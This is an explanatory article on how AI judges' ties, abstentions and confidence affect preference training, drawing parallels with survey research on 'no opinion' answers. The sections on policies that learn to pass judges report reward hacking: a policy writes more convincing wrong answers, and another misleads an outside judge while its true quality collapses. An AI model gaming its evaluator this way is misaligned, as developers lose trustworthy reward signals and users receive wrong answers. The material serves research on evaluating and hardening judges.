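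Developers often base a pair's weight on the gap between its two scores, which measures how much better one response is rather than how sure the judge is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use this gap. The scaled Bradley-Terry loss multiplies the ordinary loss by the gap, so pairs with equal scores have no effect. The other method subtracts the gap from the reward margin inside the loss, so training aims for a wider margin when the gap is large. When the scores are equal, this method reduces to the ordinary loss, so it doesn't protect training from arbitrarily chosen winners.

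### Selective judging with a guaranteed error rate

A pipeline can also accept only the verdicts the judge is confident in and send the rest to a stronger judge or a human. Jung and colleagues showed how to choose the confidence cutoff so that accepted verdicts agree with human majorities at a guaranteed rate. They took 500 pairs with human labels and recorded the judge's choice and confidence for each. They started with a very high cutoff and lowered it in steps. At each step, they counted how many accepted verdicts disagreed with the human label and calculated an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.

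Suppose the developer wants at least 90 percent agreement, or an error rate of at most 10 percent. At one cutoff the judge accepts 200 pairs and gets 12 wrong, or 6 percent. The true error rate could be higher, but with 90 percent confidence it is below about 8.8 percent, so the cutoff passes. At the next cutoff the judge accepts 300 pairs and gets 27 wrong, or 9 percent. The upper bound is now about 11.5 percent, so the search stops and the developer keeps the previous cutoff.

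The resulting guarantee, which holds for at least a share 1 − δ of possible calibration sets, is

$$P(\text{judge agrees with humans} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

where λ is the cutoff, α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement and δ is the chance of failure, which the researchers set to 10 percent. Testing the cutoffs in a fixed order keeps that chance low. The method can fail only if it accepts the first cutoff that is truly too low, and the upper bound gives this a chance of at most 10 percent.

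The guarantee holds even if the judge's confidence predicts accuracy poorly, but then few verdicts pass. Jung and colleagues obtained a better confidence score by prompting the judge five times, each with different examples of human preferences, and averaging the probabilities. This reduced GPT-4-turbo's average calibration gap on chat responses from about 22 points to 10.

They also arranged judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B judged each pair first, GPT-3.5 judged the pairs where Mistral's confidence was too low, and GPT-4 judged what remained. Each judge had its own confidence cutoff, calibrated on the pairs that earlier judges had left. On Chatbot Arena data with a target of 85 percent agreement with humans, the cascade gave a verdict on 63.2 percent of pairs and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4 made only 17.5 percent of the judgments. When GPT-4 judged every pair,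 it agreed with humans about 78 percent of the time.

The cascade's abstentions partly reflected disagreement among people. On average, 90.2 percent of human annotators sided with the majority on pairs where the cascade gave a verdict, compared with 81.5 percent where it abstained. With three to five annotators per pair, random choices alone would give 69 to 75 percent, so 81.5 percent is weaker agreement than it appears. Many of the abstained pairs were therefore contested, and a stronger judge could not have settled all of them.

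Later methods accept more verdicts by offering a weaker guarantee. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) averages the judge's probability for A over both response orders and treats verdicts as less certain when the average is closer to one half. It bounds the error rate among accepted verdicts on average across calibration sets, whereas Jung and colleagues bound it with high probability for the set in use. With 100 accepted calibration pairs and a 10 percent target, SCOPE allows nine errors and Jung and colleagues' method allows five. On MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted 24.6 percent of verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 54.3 percent from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

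Badshah and colleagues dropped pairs that humans had called ties, so their guarantee does not cover cases where a judge picks a winner between equal responses. Including ties can make agreement with humans much harder to reach. On Auto-J, a benchmark that includes them, Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with humans only 63.2 percent of the time, and their cascade had to abstain on more than half the pairs to reach 80 percent agreement.

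A judge's error rate also depends on how abstentions are counted. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) sends doubtful pairs to humans and counts each abstention as a loss of zero. By this count, a judge that abstained on 90 percent of pairs and got half of the rest wrong would have an error rate of 5 percent, but half of its verdicts in the training data would be wrong. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the approach from pairs to larger sets of candidates.

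### Why the guarantee lapses during training

These guarantees assume that the calibration pairs and the new pairs come from the same distribution. Preference training breaks this assumption because it changes the policy's responses. Suppose 6 percent of accepted verdicts on the original policy's proofs are wrong. The policy learns from those verdicts, including the wrong ones, and starts writing flawed proofs in a polished style that the judge rates highly. The judge's confidence stays high and it accepts just as many verdicts, but more of them are wrong. The old calibration pairs contain no such proofs, so the calculated error rate does not change.

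Jung and colleagues tested their method on unfamiliar models by splitting the Chatbot Arena data so that no model appeared in both the calibration and test sets. The cascade still met its 85 percent target in 91 percent of splits, although it gave a verdict on only 55.4 percent of pairs. This suggests that the guarantee can hold across ordinary differences between models, but none of these models had trained against the judges in the cascade. Badshah and colleagues warn that strategic behaviour by models may weaken such guarantees.

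A developer can restore the guarantee by collecting human labels on the current policy's responses and choosing a new cutoff, but the new guarantee lasts only until the policy changes again. Lambert estimates that each human comparison costs a dollar or more, so 500 new labels would cost at least about $500 each time, or several times that with several annotators per pair.

### Confident errors

The main objection to treating ties as uncertainty is that measured doubt can be low even when the judge is wrong. In a study of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the 16 tested on repeated calls, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But it also had the strongest position bias, choosing the response in one position about 69 percent of the time, and it agreed with the correct label on JudgeBench only 64.5 percent of the time. A developer who measured doubt only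 through repeated calls would have rated it the most trustworthy of the 16.

Swapping the order of the responses exposes position bias, but not a bias towards some feature of the responses themselves. If a judge prefers the more polished of two proofs, it will pick that proof in both orders, on every call and with high probability. All three measures would show almost no doubt even if the polished proof were wrong. Weighting by confidence would then make training worse, because the judge's systematic mistakes would get full weight while the comparisons it was unsure about would get little.

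How much this matters depends on the judge and the task. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the correct label about 96 percent of the time, so they made few errors, confident or not. Response length also had almost no effect on the verdicts of any of the 21 judges, although the researchers tested only one set of instructions. The danger is greater with cheap judges and with responses too hard for the judge to check.

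Escalation does not catch these errors either, because it sends humans only the pairs on which the judge seems unsure. Developers therefore also need human labels on a random sample of the judge's confident verdicts.

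## The case for treating a rising tie rate as a warning about the judge

A change in the tie rate during training is more informative about a judge than a few ties are, because every judge ties on some pairs. Suppose a judge picks a winner on 80 percent of pairs at the start of training and on 40 percent a few weeks later. It may be that the responses differ in quality as much as before but the judge's verdicts no longer reflect those differences. If so, the developer should repair or replace the judge, because neither discarding the ties nor training on them recovers the lost information about which response is better.

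A judge can stop telling responses apart in two ways. It can change, for example because the developer trains it alongside the policy or rewrites its instructions. It can also stay the same while the policy starts producing responses whose faults the judge cannot detect.

### Scores that bunch near the maximum

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from researchers at Meta and two American universities, is an early description of a judge that changed during training. One model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, played three roles. As the policy, it wrote seven responses to each prompt. As the judge, it scored each response 11 times on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the scores. As the "meta-judge", it compared two of its own judgments of the same response and picked the more accurate one. The researchers trained the policy for four rounds, and in the first two they also trained the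 judge on the meta-judge's choices.

The five-point scale often produced ties, so the researchers averaged many scores. As training went on, the responses' scores approached the maximum, and further improvement became hard to detect. The judge's training made this worse. At first the meta-judge preferred the judgment with the higher score 63 percent of the time, but one round later it did so 98 percent of the time, so the judge learned to give higher scores. The judge's mean score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7, and the researchers concluded that this drift had made it less able to tell responses apart.

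Better responses cannot explain the rise in the mean, because the researchers measured it on responses from the original model. They also report how often the judge agreed with GPT-4 on about 170 pairs of these responses, both with ties counted as half right and with ties excluded. The difference between the two figures implies that the judge tied on roughly 10 percent of the pairs after the first round and 23 percent after the second. When it did pick a winner, it agreed with GPT-4 about 57 percent of the time after both rounds.

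The warning predicts this pattern, but the evidence is thin. In a comparison run that never trained the judge on its own judgments, the implied tie rate fell from 22 to 4 percent between the second and third rounds, so large swings can occur without such training. The policy also kept improving, and its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9 percent before training to 39.4 percent after four rounds. A judge whose scores are bunching can evidently still supply useful comparisons for some time.

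Saturation, in which a judge gives nearly all responses the same score, can also appear without any training of the judge. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on machine translation, describes judges that often give the maximum score when they see one translation at a time but saturate much less when they see the whole group of candidates together. Survey researchers use the term satisficing for a similar habit in people, who may settle for an acceptable answer to save effort. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) reports that when researchers tried to choose among newer and cheaper models for writing summaries, a judge's scores for qualities such as faithfulness and completeness no longer ranked the models.

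When a judge ties responses at the top of the scale, it may have missed a difference, or the responses may all be excellent. A better test uses pairs with a known difference. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* used passages with different relevance grades and counted a tie when the judge's preference reversed with the order of the passages, so every tie hid a real difference. Ties were more common when the grades were closer, and the judges seldom picked the worse passage in both orders. The paper concludes that the judges failed to detect the gap and defaulted to a tie, although they may always have had this weakness.

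Equal scores are sometimes correct because the criteria don't separate the responses. *RuACT* (2026) tracked individual rubric criteria while a small Qwen model trained on medical questions. In 122,768 observations, each covering one criterion and one group of responses, every response met the criterion 35.69 percent of the time and none did 25.19 percent of the time. If a criterion requires advice to see a doctor and every response gives it, the judge should pass them all. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) labels groups with equal scores "Saturation, not rubric failure". Such groups still give the policy no training signal, but the remedy is a harder criterion, because a new judge would return the same verdicts.

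### How the judging protocol changes the tie rate

A developer can also raise or lower the tie rate by changing how the judge works, and see whether accuracy changes too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with rubric-based judges in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on either medical or scientific questions. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the larger GPT-OSS-20B, which gave eight combinations of policy, subject and judge.

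In the standard protocol, the judge considered one criterion per call, wrote a short critique and then answered true or false. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met. The policy wrote eight responses to each question and was trained on their rewards with GRPO.

Zhang and colleagues used two measures of how well the rewards separated the responses:

- The response-level reward tie rate is the share of pairs within a group that have identical rewards, averaged over all groups.
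- The group-level reward uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward.

In one example, six responses have a reward of 0.8, one has 0.6 and one has 0. These eight responses form 28 pairs, of which 15 are ties between the six equal rewards, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 53.6 percent. GRPO can still learn from this group because two of its rewards are lower than the rest. A run can therefore have a high tie rate even when GRPO can learn from most of its groups.

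The researchers measured the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses. Three stronger models decided by majority vote whether each response met each criterion, and the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those labels.

The first change was to have the judge assess all the criteria in one call, which is cheaper. This raised the tie rate in seven of the eight settings:

| Judge | Policy | Medicine, separate calls → one call | Science, separate calls → one call |
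|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.3% → 39.4% | 32.5% → 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | 38.0% → 41.4% | 26.3% → 63.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.8% → 31.8% | 32.8% → 32.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8% → 35.9% | 28.9% → 35.9% |

The judge's accuracy also fell in seven of the eight settings, so in at least six of them the judge both tied more often and became less accurate. The share of uniform groups rose in all eight, and the largest increase was from 2.6 to 33.8 percent.

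The smaller judge became more lenient when it graded the whole list at once. It correctly passed more of the criteria that a response met, but also wrongly passed more that the response missed, especially those early or midway through the list. A judge that passes nearly everything gives responses nearly equal totals, so leniency probably explains both the extra ties and the lost accuracy.

This is the best evidence for treating a rise in ties as a warning, though the tie rates come from one run per setting and cover only the first 80 training steps. Policies trained under different protocols also diverged, so some of the difference in ties may come from their responses. The effect on the trained policies was modest. GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that took no part in training, graded them on two test sets per subject. Policies trained with a single call had the higher average score in only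 six of the 16 comparisons. But where the tie rate more than doubled, from 26.3 to 63.6 percent, average scores on the two test sets fell only from 0.558 to 0.547 and from 0.516 to 0.494.

### Fewer ties without better judgment

The second change replaced the true-or-false verdict on each criterion with a rating from 0 to 10. This lowered the tie rate in all eight settings, partly because ratings allow more possible totals. With seven equally weighted criteria, there are 71 possible totals instead of 8.

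Ratings made the smaller judge more accurate in three of its four settings but made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four. The comparison is imperfect because the two formats need different measures of accuracy. A wrong true-or-false verdict counts as a full error, while a rating one point off counts as a tenth of one. Even so, nothing suggests that the judge became much better at recognizing what a response contained.

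Policies trained on ratings still had the higher average score in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Ratings can give partial credit to a response that covers half of a criterion, whereas a true-or-false verdict must count the criterion as either met or unmet. A developer who switches to ratings can reasonably expect somewhat better training, but a fall in the tie rate would not show that the judge had become more accurate.

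The third change concerned the critique, and its results further weaken the case for treating a rising tie rate as a warning about the judge. In one setting, with GPT-OSS-20B judging Qwen3-1.7B on medicine, dropping the critique raised the tie rate from 34.8 to 69.4 percent and the share of uniform groups from 6.2 to 38.8 percent. The trained policy's two test scores barely changed, from 0.261 to 0.262 and from 0.321 to 0.323.

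The smaller judge tied more often in all four of its settings, by 1 to 8 points, when it gave its verdict before its critique rather than in the standard order. Yet the policies trained on those verdicts had higher average scores in all eight comparisons, in one case 0.346 against 0.302. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict.

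Some of the differences that the standard order produced may have been noise. Two equally good responses can get different totals because the judge misread one of them, and such errors lower the tie rate, as they do in the Rao-Kupper model. A rising tie rate can therefore be a sign that the judge has become too lenient, but a judge that has become erratic will probably declare fewer ties.

### Why a constant score adds no ranking

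Saturation also matters when the judge supplies only part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write reasoning that a second, frozen model used to solve a problem. Half the reward depended on whether the solution was correct. The other half was a score for the quality of the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning improved the frozen model's chance of success.

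Suppose a judge gives the same quality score, c, to every piece of reasoning for a problem. Let q₀ be the frozen model's chance of success without help, and qᵢ its chance with the help of reasoning i. The expected reward is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2} q_i + \tfrac{1}{2} c\,(q_i - q_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + c)\,q_i - \tfrac{1}{2} c\,q_0$$

The last term is the same for every response to the problem, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The factor in front of qᵢ is positive and also the same for every response, so the reward ranks the responses by qᵢ alone, as it would without a judge.

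For example, suppose q₀ is 0.4 and two pieces of reasoning raise the chance of success to 0.5 and 0.8. If the judge gives both a perfect score of 1, the expected rewards are 0.30 and 0.60. If it gives both a score of 0.5, they are 0.275 and 0.50. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1 and 1 in both cases. A generous judge and a severe one therefore have the same effect if each gives both pieces of reasoning the same score.

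Something close to this happened when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was the judge. Of 600 scores logged during training, 573 were exactly 1.0. The policy trained with this judge solved 51.5 percent of a set of programming problems, about the same as the 52.3 percent for a policy rewarded only for correct solutions. A policy trained with a scoring model that Han and colleagues had taught to tell sound reasoning from subtly flawed versions solved 54.9 percent. The Qwen judge therefore probably missed real differences in quality. Nothing indicates that it could ever detect them, so its high tie rate was a reason to distrust it from the start.

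When the judge supplies the whole reward, a group in which nearly all responses get the same score can be worse than one in which they all do, because GRPO turns a single slightly lower score into a large negative advantage, even if the reason for it is trivial. The second of the two protocol measures doesn't include these groups because their scores aren't uniform.

Overall figures for a judge can hide the problem. Landesberg notes that a judge's scores may correlate well with quality across a whole dataset because some prompts get better answers than others. But training depends on differences between responses to the same prompt, and a judge that gives many of them the same top score can only choose among those by chance. Suppose a judge names a winner on 30 percent of pairs and is right on 80 percent of those. If a coin flip settles each tie, it picks the better response 59 percent of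 the time, so a developer who looked only at the decisive verdicts would overestimate the judge.

### A policy that learns to pass

The judge can also stay the same while the policy changes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The model wrote four answers to each question, and DPO trained it on pairs of one answer the judge had accepted and one it had rejected. Zhou also checked all the final answers against the known solutions, but never used that check in training.

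After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but true accuracy was still about 0.20. To find the cause, Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training, using 128 test problems. The judge accepted 65 percent of the wrong answers from before training and 89 percent of those from after. Since the judge had not changed, the policy must have learned to write more convincing errors.

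Zhou measures discrimination as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. On the full test set, discrimination fell from 0.313 to 0.059, which is close to accepting answers regardless of correctness. When another run used the known solutions as the reward instead of the judge, the judge's pass rate did not drift away from true accuracy, so the inflation came from training against the judge.

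The study does not report tie rates, but the formula for tied groups gives a rough estimate if p is the judge's pass rate and its verdicts are independent. Two answers then get the same verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is about 60 percent at a pass rate of 0.72 and 89 percent at 0.94. Between those pass rates, the share of questions whose four answers all get the same verdict, and which therefore supply no training pair, would rise from 27 to 78 percent. The actual rates were probably higher, because some questions are easier than others and verdicts on the same question are therefore not independent.

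A developer who saw ties rise from 60 to 89 percent could easily mistake it for success, because a policy that had really learned to solve 94 percent of the problems, scored by a judge that made no mistakes, would have produced the same pass rate and tie rate.

The pairs that matter most contain one correct and one wrong answer. The judge accepted about 96 percent of correct answers both before and after training, but on the full test set it went from accepting 65 percent of wrong answers to accepting 91 percent. If the verdicts are again independent, the chance of a tie on such a pair rises from 64 to 88 percent. The share of decisive verdicts that favour the correct answer falls from 93 to 74 percent.

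A developer who discarded the ties would thus have fewer and worse verdicts left. If the judge had merely become more cautious, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that the remaining verdicts would be better. The same increase in ties can therefore accompany either better or worse verdicts.

Other judges would have given little protection. Without any retraining, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and the larger Qwen3-14B all lost more than half their discrimination on the same answers. A panel that accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agreed still passed 55 percent of the wrong ones. Making the judge write its own solution before assessing the answer worked better. On the test problems, it then accepted 1.2 percent of wrong answers, compared with 71.9 percent when the instruction only told it to recompute. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem, and in a similar test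 on programming tasks it made the smallest judge less reliable.

Training against a judge does not always end this way. When the policy could reason step by step and solved 76 to 88 percent of the problems, the pass rate exceeded true accuracy by only 9 to 13 points, because few wrong answers were left to disguise. Zhou also repeated the experiment five times with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, and the pass rate became inflated in three runs.

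### Top scores from good and bad judges

Near-maximum scores alone do not show whether the judge has failed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that score directly with judges that reason first. They trained both kinds to imitate the 0-to-9 scores of gpt-oss-120b, a stronger model. They then trained three policies against these judges and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results as an outside judge.

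Policies reached almost the highest possible reward under both kinds of judge. With the direct judges, the outside judge's scores eventually fell while the training reward stayed high, but with the reasoning judges the outside scores rose too. A developer who saw only the training rewards would have found the same saturation in both cases.

This is a fair reply to anyone who would stop training as soon as the scores bunch at the top, but it is weaker than it first looks. Liu and colleagues found that the policies trained with reasoning judges earned their high scores from the outside judge with outputs that misled it too. Rising scores from a second AI judge are therefore poor evidence that the first one still works.

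Testing the judges beforehand would not have revealed the difference either. On ordinary responses, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect agreement, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. Yet the outside judge rated the policy trained against the direct judge much lower than the one trained against the reasoning judge.

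Exact ties would probably have been rare in these runs, even when scores were near the maximum, because the reward was the probability-weighted average of the judge's possible scores. GRPO would have kept learning from tiny differences in that average, whether or not they reflected quality.

A judge can fail even when ties are impossible. Liu and colleagues also trained judges that compared two responses and had to pick one. The direct version agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90 percent of test pairs. The policy trained against it still learned to win comparisons while its rating from the outside judge collapsed, and the tie rate stayed at zero throughout training.

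## What survey experiments found about "no opinion" answers

A tie or an abstention doesn't show whether an AI judge couldn't tell two responses apart or skipped most of the work of comparing them. Pollsters face the same problem with people. Someone who answers "don't know" when asked whether the government should abolish the estate tax may have no view, or may have one they can't be bothered to work out. Survey researchers have tried to separate these explanations since the 1960s, partly through experiments that offer a "no opinion" option to only some respondents.

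In surveys, a "no opinion" answer corresponds to an abstention, and the neutral midpoint of a rating scale is the closest match to a tie. Surveys usually record the two answers separately.

### Two explanations for the same answer

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the first explanation in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions in interviews years apart. On several issues, a person's first answer barely predicted the later one. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and had picked an answer more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. They pull the result towards an even split. For example, if 70 percent of people with a view support a policy and a fifth of the sample guesses, measured support is 66 percent. Offering a "no opinion" option should remove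 these guesses.

People who change their answers aren't necessarily guessing, though. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people answer political questions using whatever ideas are "at the top of their heads". Someone may oppose the estate tax after reading about a family that had to sell its farm, and support it after reading about an idle heir. The two answers conflict, but each reflects something the person cares about.

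The psychologist Jon Krosnick offered a different account in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). To answer well, people have to search their memory for relevant beliefs and combine them into a judgment. When this takes too much effort, some people satisfice, settling for an answer that is good enough. In the weak form, they search and combine carelessly, and may choose the first option that sounds reasonable or agree with whatever the question asserts. In the strong form, they skip both steps and may rate very different things the same, endorse the status quo or say "don't know". Krosnick expected more satisficing on difficult questions and less among people with more ability and motivation.

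Both theories predict that "don't know" will be most common on hard questions and among people who know little about them, so counting who says it can't show which theory is right. Their predictions differ on what happens when a survey drops the option. If the people who would have chosen it have no views, they will guess, and the data will get worse. If they were satisficing, at least some will now make the effort to think about the question and report a real opinion.

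### The 2002 experiments

Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) tested this in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, using nine experiments from three household surveys conducted face to face and by telephone around 1990.

People chose "no opinion" more often if they had less education, answered in secret instead of aloud, or put little effort into the interview, and also when the question came later. These results fit satisficing, but non-attitudes could explain much of them too. People with less education may have fewer political opinions, people without opinions have little reason to try hard, and ignorance is easier to admit in secret. The effect of a question's position is the best evidence for satisficing, because people tire during an interview but don't lose their opinions. However, later questions may also have covered more obscure topics.

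The more important test compared the quality of answers with and without the "no opinion" option. Krosnick and colleagues measured quality in two ways. The first was consistency over time, because a person with a real opinion should usually give the same answer when asked again.

The second was whether answers responded to a change in the question that ought to matter. Suppose researchers tell half their respondents that a clean-up programme would cost each household $10 and tell the other half $100. Among people with an opinion, support might be 70 percent at $10 and 40 percent at $100. People who guess will split evenly at both prices, so if a fifth of the sample guesses, the difference shrinks from 30 points to 24.

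Leaving out the "no opinion" option did not lower quality on either measure. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that the option may not improve the data and may stop surveys from recording some real opinions.

This evidence rules out widespread guessing more firmly than moderate guessing. Suppose people with opinions repeat their answer 90 percent of the time and people who guess repeat theirs half the time. If 15 percent of the sample would have said "no opinion" and all of them guess when that option is missing, overall consistency falls to 84 percent. If only a third of them guess, it falls to 88 percent, a drop that a survey could easily miss. Someone with no view who always picks the first option out of habit will also look perfectly reliable, as an AI judge with a strong position bias can.

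### The 2024 reassessment

Many survey organizations took the 2002 findings as a reason to leave out the "no opinion" option. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) re-examined that practice for online polls in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*. They asked 4,810 Americans from an online panel whether they supported or opposed eight policies, on subjects including abortion, border security, the minimum wage and the estate tax. A random half could also answer "don't know", and everyone could skip questions. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

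People without the "don't know" option skipped only 10 of 19,240 questions. Those who had it gave no opinion on 2,868, or 15 percent. The rate was 38.5 percent on the estate tax, 20 percent on capital gains tax, and between about 6 and 13 percent on the other six subjects. Among people who correctly answered at most one of five factual questions about politics, the option raised the rate of non-answers by more than 20 percentage points. The increase was about 10 points among those who answered four or five correctly. In the 2002 study, people with less education were also the most likely to choose the option.

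If people guess when they can't answer "no opinion", forced answers should be closer to an even split. Across the whole sample, offering the option moved opinion among people who expressed a view away from an even split by an average of only 1 point, which could easily be chance. Only the 3-point shift on COVID vaccine mandates was statistically significant, and with eight questions there is a one-in-three chance that at least one would be significant by luck.

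The results were different for the 18 percent of respondents who knew least about politics. Offering them a "don't know" option moved opinion by 10 points on the estate tax, 7.2 points on abortion and 5.6 points on an infrastructure bill, all in the predicted direction. Three significant results out of eight are far more than chance would usually produce. When these respondents had to choose, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax. When they could say "don't know", only 39 percent of those who expressed a view wanted to keep it, so forcing a choice had hidden a clear majority against keeping it. The best-informed group barely changed on any of these three questions. But on capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates, even the least informed group did not shift as predicted.

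Elkjær and Wlezien also asked people how sure they were of each answer. People offered a "don't know" option were more confident in the answers they gave, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. The researchers treat this as evidence for non-attitudes, since satisficing theory doesn't predict it. But people with real, weakly held opinions would also be less sure of their answers and might prefer "don't know", so the result doesn't show that people who choose "don't know" have no opinion.

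The most useful number is an estimate of how many would-be "don't know" answers become guesses when the option is missing. Elkjær and Wlezien put it at 37 percent overall, 73 percent for people with little political knowledge and 4 percent for people with a lot. Applied to the share of each group that would choose "don't know", these figures give the following counts per 1,000 answers:

| Respondents | Would say "don't know" | Guess when they must choose | Have a real view |
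|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 56 | 94 |
| Little political knowledge | 225 | 164 | 61 |
| Much political knowledge | 107 | 4 | 103 |

The estimates assume that people who satisfice hold the same views, on average, as people who answer. They are probably imprecise, because the overall shift they account for was not statistically significant. But they explain why that shift was so small. If 68 percent of people with a view support a policy, 56 guesses per 1,000 answers lower measured support by only 1 point.

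Later in the survey, the researchers repeated three questions with the two conditions swapped. One respondent, who had answered "don't know" about the estate tax the first time but no longer had that option the second time, wrote to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

The 2024 study supports part of the earlier conclusion, since most people who said "don't know" seem to have had a view, and dropping the option changed overall opinion very little. It differs from the 2002 study on poorly informed people and obscure issues, where dropping the option can change which side appears to have a majority. Both sets of results could be right, because Krosnick and colleagues measured consistency and responsiveness, while Elkjær and Wlezien measured the balance of opinion.

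### The question matters more than the person

The way a survey offers a "don't know" answer has a large effect on how many people give no opinion. *Public opinion without opinions?* (van de Maat, 2019) describes a Dutch experiment in which 5,728 people answered 14 opinion questions in one of four versions. The rate of non-answers was 16 percent when both the question and the list of answers mentioned "don't know", and 14 percent when only the list did. It fell to 1 percent when people could skip a question but saw no "don't know" answer, even though the introduction had told them they could skip. The fourth version required people to choose an answer before continuing.

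The four groups were very similar, so the share of people without opinions cannot have differed much between them. The rate of non-answers is therefore a poor measure of how many people lack a view, and is useful mainly for comparing questions or periods in which the "no opinion" option was offered in the same way. The same is true of an AI judge's tie rate.

If satisficing were mainly a personal trait, the same kinds of people should do it in every survey. Bais, Schouten and Toepoel (2022) checked this in *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?*, using ten surveys of one Dutch panel on a wide range of topics between June 2012 and December 2013. They counted eight behaviours, including "don't know" answers, neutral answers and identical answers to a whole series of questions, and compared people by age and education, which they used as rough measures of cognitive ability.

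Younger and less educated people gave relatively more "don't know" answers in several surveys, but no age or education group showed any of the habits consistently across all or almost all of them. A group that showed a habit more than others in one survey often showed it less in another. Among people aged 65 to 74, the share of "don't know" answers ranged from 0 to 16 percent across surveys, while the share of neutral answers ranged only from 21 to 28 percent. Bais and colleagues conclude that the survey and its questions probably matter more than the respondent's cognitive ability.

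Group averages can hide individuals who respond consistently. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Investigating Response Patterns across Surveys* (2020), found signs of such consistency mainly in answering quickly, answering slowly and saying "won't tell". Refusing to answer therefore seems to be more of a personal habit than saying "don't know". An AI judge's refusals may likewise depend more on which model is judging than on how hard the pair is to judge, which is another reason to count them separately from ties.

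### Human ratings of AI responses

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, an ICML position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), argues that people who rate AI responses face many of the same difficulties as survey respondents. They may have to judge a technical answer they don't understand or a trivial one they don't care about, and they usually have to give a score either way. The paper says that developers have worked hard on combining human ratings but have rarely asked whether each rating expresses a preference. The problem extends to AI judges, because developers often test them by their agreement with human labels, and that agreement isn't evidence of a good judge if the people were guessing.

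The paper sorts ratings into four categories. To illustrate them, the researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with language models, for cases in which one person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and classified each by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
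|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference exists | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
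| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The different scores for the same greeting don't prove that the annotator had no preference. Satisficing would explain them equally well, since few people would think hard about how to score "Hi there!". PRISM also showed people responses from several models side by side at the start of a conversation, so the greeting may have scored lower next to a warmer one. The classification is partly circular because the researchers treated a large swing as a non-attitude when they could think of no reason to prefer one score over another. It is therefore unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content this way.

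The 44 cases also don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers chose them for their inconsistency. Estimates of inconsistency vary widely. The same person's ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20 percent of 683 pairs of similar items, but in about 55 percent of a much larger pool of pairs used as a robustness check.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, provides a cleaner test because it includes prompts that differ mainly in wording. For this dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. One pair asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0. Ratings differed by more than 30 points for 24 percent of annotators on this pair and 22 percent on a pair about finding flaws in software,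 but for only 5 percent on a pair of harmless questions about where bank executives had studied. This fits the idea that people's answers depend more on wording when the subject is unfamiliar, though three pairs is a small sample.

### Flipped labels and replies to critics

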